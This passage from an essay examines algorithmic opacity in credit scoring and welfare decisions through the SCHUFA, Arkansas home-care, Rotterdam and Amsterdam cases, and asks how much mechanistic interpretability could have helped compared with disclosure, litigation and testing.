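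Hubrig welcomes the presumption but thinks the court has reduced a right of democratic control to a means of limiting damage after the fact. Someone who only wants to know how SCHUFA rates her, before she applies for anything, cannot demand the weights. The court even questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Hubrig's objection is strong for anyone who wants to correct a problem before they are refused a flat or a loan, but it matters less to someone who has already been turned down. For her, the more important uncertainty is how detailed the explanation must be, which the court left for the Dresden court to decide.

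### The models SCHUFA uses

SCHUFA names two methods it currently uses for credit scoring, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, neither of which is a neural network. It does not specify which scores use which method.

Logistic regression works much like a scorecard. If p is the probability that a borrower defaults, the model calculates

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the borrower and each b is a weight learned from past cases. Suppose the total is −3 for someone with a clean record, which corresponds to a default risk of 4.7%. If a missed payment adds 1.5, her risk rises to 18%. A second black mark worth another 1.5 would raise it to 50%. Each mark adds the same amount to the total, so a lender can turn the weights into points and print them in a table.

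Gradient tree boosting is harder to interpret. It starts with a small decision tree that makes rough predictions, then adds a second tree that predicts the errors of the first, a third that predicts the errors that remain, and so on. The final score is the sum of the outputs of all the trees, often hundreds. Anyone with access to the model can read each test in each tree, but the effect of one fact may be spread over many trees and depend on the other facts in the file.

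Blasek, a law professor, says that SCHUFA's six older industry scores used more than 250 criteria, and that over 100 of these were partly hard to explain. Opacity by scale may therefore have contributed to the problem, at least for the boosted models. But SCHUFA had shown its methods to outside experts and to the data protection authority. Consumers could not know the weights because SCHUFA withheld them, and no court had to consider whether an expert could have made sense of them.

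In March 2026 SCHUFA began replacing these scores with one that anybody can recalculate. The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA describes it as the sum of points for 12 criteria, which makes it a scorecard. In *SCHUFA-Score*, Bergmann (2026) reports that an existing mortgage, for example, is worth up to 55 points, and that the old scores will remain in use until the end of 2028. Blasek quotes the head of SCHUFA as saying that the company does not use complex AI models because they would be harder to explain.

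Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone. The vzbv report collects complaints that German advice centers received between March and May 2026. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts could not understand why he scored 695. Others objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Advisers select striking cases for the report, so it cannot show how common such complaints are.

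Selbst and Barocas would call these rules nonintuitive, because people can add up their points and still not see why a criterion should predict default. Blasek wonders whether SCHUFA has merely moved consumers from one black box to another, since its only answer to questions about a criterion may be that the statistics support it.

In another complaint, a person wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and it did not tell him where its figure came from. He knew which entry was wrong and needed a cheaper way to correct it, which no explanation of the model could have provided.

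### The cuts to home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help people with disabilities at home. Nurses used to assess each person and set the hours using their own judgment, but in 2016 the state gave this decision to an algorithm. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes how the new system cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

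Dobbs's assessor could not explain the cut, and other people could not get an explanation either. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who sued the state on behalf of several of them, recalled that nurses told his clients the computer had made the decision.

InterRAI, a network of health researchers, had designed the algorithm as a kind of flowchart, and it did not learn from data on its own. It used about 60 items from a much longer assessment to sort people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours. The lawsuit revealed that, for some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one of a few items meant losing dozens of hours a month.

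It also revealed that the program did not always follow the flowchart. In court, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led InterRAI, to work out one client's correct category from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the program had used the wrong calculation for her. The company that installed the software had also used a version that left out diabetes. A separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, in most cases reducing their hours.

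Several kinds of opacity overlapped here. The recipients did not know the rule because the state had not explained it to them, and many could not have worked through 60 medical items without help. State officials had the rule but did not know that the program departed from it, so they lacked what Creel calls structural transparency. A lawsuit was needed to overcome the secrecy, and an expert had to apply the rule by hand to expose the mistake.

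Mechanistic interpretability would not have applied, since there was no learned algorithm. The state could have found the errors with a much older method, by having a second programmer code the flowchart independently and comparing the two programs' results on past assessments. The cosmologists of the Dark Energy Survey found their coding errors in a similar way.

Correcting the code did not settle whether the rule and its inputs were sensible. De Liban kept a list of absurd results. In one, an assessor had recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee. In May 2018 a state judge barred the method because Arkansas had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The state later switched to another assessment system.

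### Rotterdam's fraud model, rebuilt by journalists

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. An investigation could lead to a recipient's payments being stopped, though the model did not stop payments itself. The people it selected had no practical way to find out what had raised their scores.

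Reporters at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model through freedom-of-information requests and published their analysis as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city gave them the list of variables, the code and eventually the model file. It also released, apparently by accident, data about the people the model had been trained on. With all this, the reporters could run the model themselves.

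The model used gradient boosting, with 315 variables and 500 decision trees, and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. A clerk could trace a single score by hand, but it would be tedious. If the file went through five tests in each tree and each test took ten seconds, the work would take about seven hours. The clerk would still not know the general rule, because another file would take different branches. For example, one tree might test whether a person has children only after separating men from women, so that having children raised a woman's score but didn't change a man's. This makes the model the clearest example of opacity by scale among the five cases.

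The reporters learned much of what they did without having to understand the model's inner workings. The list of variables alone showed that the city considered things such as the length of a person's last relationship, how often she had emailed the city and whether she played sports. The documentation showed that the model reduced some of the caseworkers' written comments to whether a comment existed, so it treated praise and criticism alike.

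The reporters made up realistic profiles, changed one or more characteristics and compared the model's scores. Women, parents, young people and people who spoke little Dutch tended to score higher than otherwise similar people. This is the resubmission test from the example of the refused applicant, done on a large scale. It shows that a characteristic matters for the profiles tested, but it could miss unusual combinations among the 315 variables.

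Interpretability could have helped here by giving a short, faithful description of all 500 trees. This would have shown which combinations raised the score, including ones that nobody thought to test. But the methods that Nanda, Lindsey and their colleagues developed look for features in the activity of a neural network, which decision trees don't have. The trees' tests already refer to named variables, so the remaining task is to summarise how the tests combine, and analysts have other tools for that, such as SHAP.

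Secrecy was the first obstacle, and removing it was enough to make public criticism of the model possible. But the city had already suspended the model in 2021, after outside reviewers raised concerns and before the reporters published their analysis. The disclosure also did little for a person the city had investigated in 2019. She could learn that the model had tended to give people like her high scores, but to explain her own score she would also have needed the file the city held on her at the time.

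### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications for a caseworker to investigate. Guo, Geiger and Braun followed the project for *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), with extensive access to the model and its results.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed for people to read. In its simplest form it calculates

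score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each x is one characteristic of the applicant, and each f is a curve learned from data that anyone can plot and inspect. The model learns by boosting, as Rotterdam's did, but it keeps the contribution of each characteristic separate. This makes it a scorecard whose points can vary gradually. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of past addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age.

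An early version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The team adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data until the gap nearly closed. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was not clearly better at finding applications that merited investigation. The city abandoned the model that November.

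Nobody could have inferred this result from the curves. Suppose a rule flags everyone with three or more past addresses. If 20 of every 100 honest Dutch applicants and 20 of every 100 honest foreign applicants have moved that often, the rule wrongly flags the same share of both groups. If those numbers are 30 and 15 in the next round, it wrongly flags honest Dutch applicants at twice the rate of honest foreign ones. Even when everyone understands the rule and it stays the same, its effects depend on who applies. The city learned its own result by measuring what happened, which Kroll would call extensional understanding.

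Interpretability therefore could not have helped Amsterdam. The model's openness was still useful because outsiders could see what the city had tried and why it failed. But the city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to treating applicants as potential fraudsters at all, whatever the results. A better explanation of how the model flagged applicants would not have answered that objection.

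### The cases by kind of opacity

Most of the cases involved more than one obstacle, so some appear more than once in the table.

| Kind of opacity | Where it occurred | What reduced it | Use of mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | CK, SCHUFA's older scores, Arkansas, Rotterdam | Court rulings, litigation and information requests | None, because it needs the access that people lacked |
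| Lack of expertise | CK, Arkansas | A court-appointed expert, and the designer of the rule | None |
| Coding errors (no structural transparency) | Arkansas | Working out one person's result by hand | None, because people had written the rule |
| Scale | Rotterdam, perhaps SCHUFA's older scores | Running the model on made-up profiles, in Rotterdam | Little, because the methods target neural networks |
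| No serious opacity about the rule | SCHUFA's new score, Amsterdam | Not applicable, though people still disputed the rule or its effects | None |

### How far five cases can be trusted

Secrecy appears in four of the five cases, but this may overstate its importance. Lawyers take cases they can hope to win, and a court can order a firm to hand over a document but cannot order it to make a complex network simple. Journalists likewise publish an investigation when they have found something. If a city had given Lighthouse Reports a model that nobody could interpret, the reporters might have had no story.

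An example with invented rates shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that secrecy is the main obstacle in 20 of every 100 unexplained refusals and scale in the other 80, and that lawyers and journalists document one in 10 of the secrecy cases but only one in 100 of the scale cases. For every 100 refusals, they would then document 2 secrecy cases and an average of 0.8 scale cases, so about 71% of the known cases would concern secrecy. The chance that five known cases would all concern secrecy is (2/2.8)⁵, or about 19%. If both kinds were equally easy to document, it would be 0.03%. A handful of cases like these could therefore all concern secrecy even if scale were the more common problem.

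How each case came to light makes the worry more concrete. Lighthouse Reports had asked authorities in several countries for their models, and Rotterdam was unusual in supplying one. Amsterdam gave reporters access to a project it had designed to be open. CK had a legal right that applied to her situation, and the German claimants thought they had one too. Someone turned down by a secret neural network might not even know that a model was involved.

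This effect is limited, however, because people usually have to begin their challenge before they know what kind of model they are dealing with. CK was asking for the bureau's formula, so its simplicity could not have been her reason for bringing the case. If lenders and agencies often used large neural networks, some of the claims that began as fights over secrecy should have uncovered one, but none of these five did. But the cases are old. The decisions in Arkansas, Rotterdam and Vienna date from 2016 to 2021, and organisations may have changed their models since.

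### How many lenders and agencies use neural networks

Surveys of the models lenders use avoid the selection effect, because they do not depend on anyone bringing a complaint. The most relevant recent figure comes from the European Central Bank's 2025 workshops. None of the 13 banks that took part scored credit with generative AI, and they mainly used decision trees.

Thirteen banks are too few to give a reliable percentage. If 21% of all banks scored credit in this way, a random sample of 13 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them, and the central bank did not pick its 13 at random. The word "mainly" also allows for a few neural networks in credit scoring. The workshops therefore support the claim that such models were uncommon among large European banks in 2025, but they do not cover online lenders, which may be quicker to adopt new methods.

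The Bank of England's 2024 survey is broader and a little older. Foundation models, the category that includes large language models, made up 17% of the AI uses that British financial firms reported. Probably few of these were loan decisions, since the survey covered everything from customer service to writing code. Only 2% of all uses involved fully autonomous decisions. But 46% of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, often because it came from another company. For these firms, a supplier's secrecy may be as much of an obstacle as the model's size.

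The share is harder to estimate reliably for public benefits, because the algorithm registers, the obvious place to count, leave out too many systems. The three benefits cases involved a flowchart, a set of decision trees and a readable sum of curves. These give some idea of what agencies were using up to 2023, but not of what they use at the end of 2026.

Neural networks may already affect applicants through fraud detection, the main use the 13 banks had for them. A bank that scores credit with decision trees may first run each application through a fraud check, where a neural network could stop it. Even a perfect explanation of the applicant's credit score would then not include the reason for her refusal. Fraud detection is also where banks have their best case for secrecy. An auditor with access to the network could use interpretability to check what it had learned to treat as suspicious,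 but the applicant would depend on the auditor to tell her.
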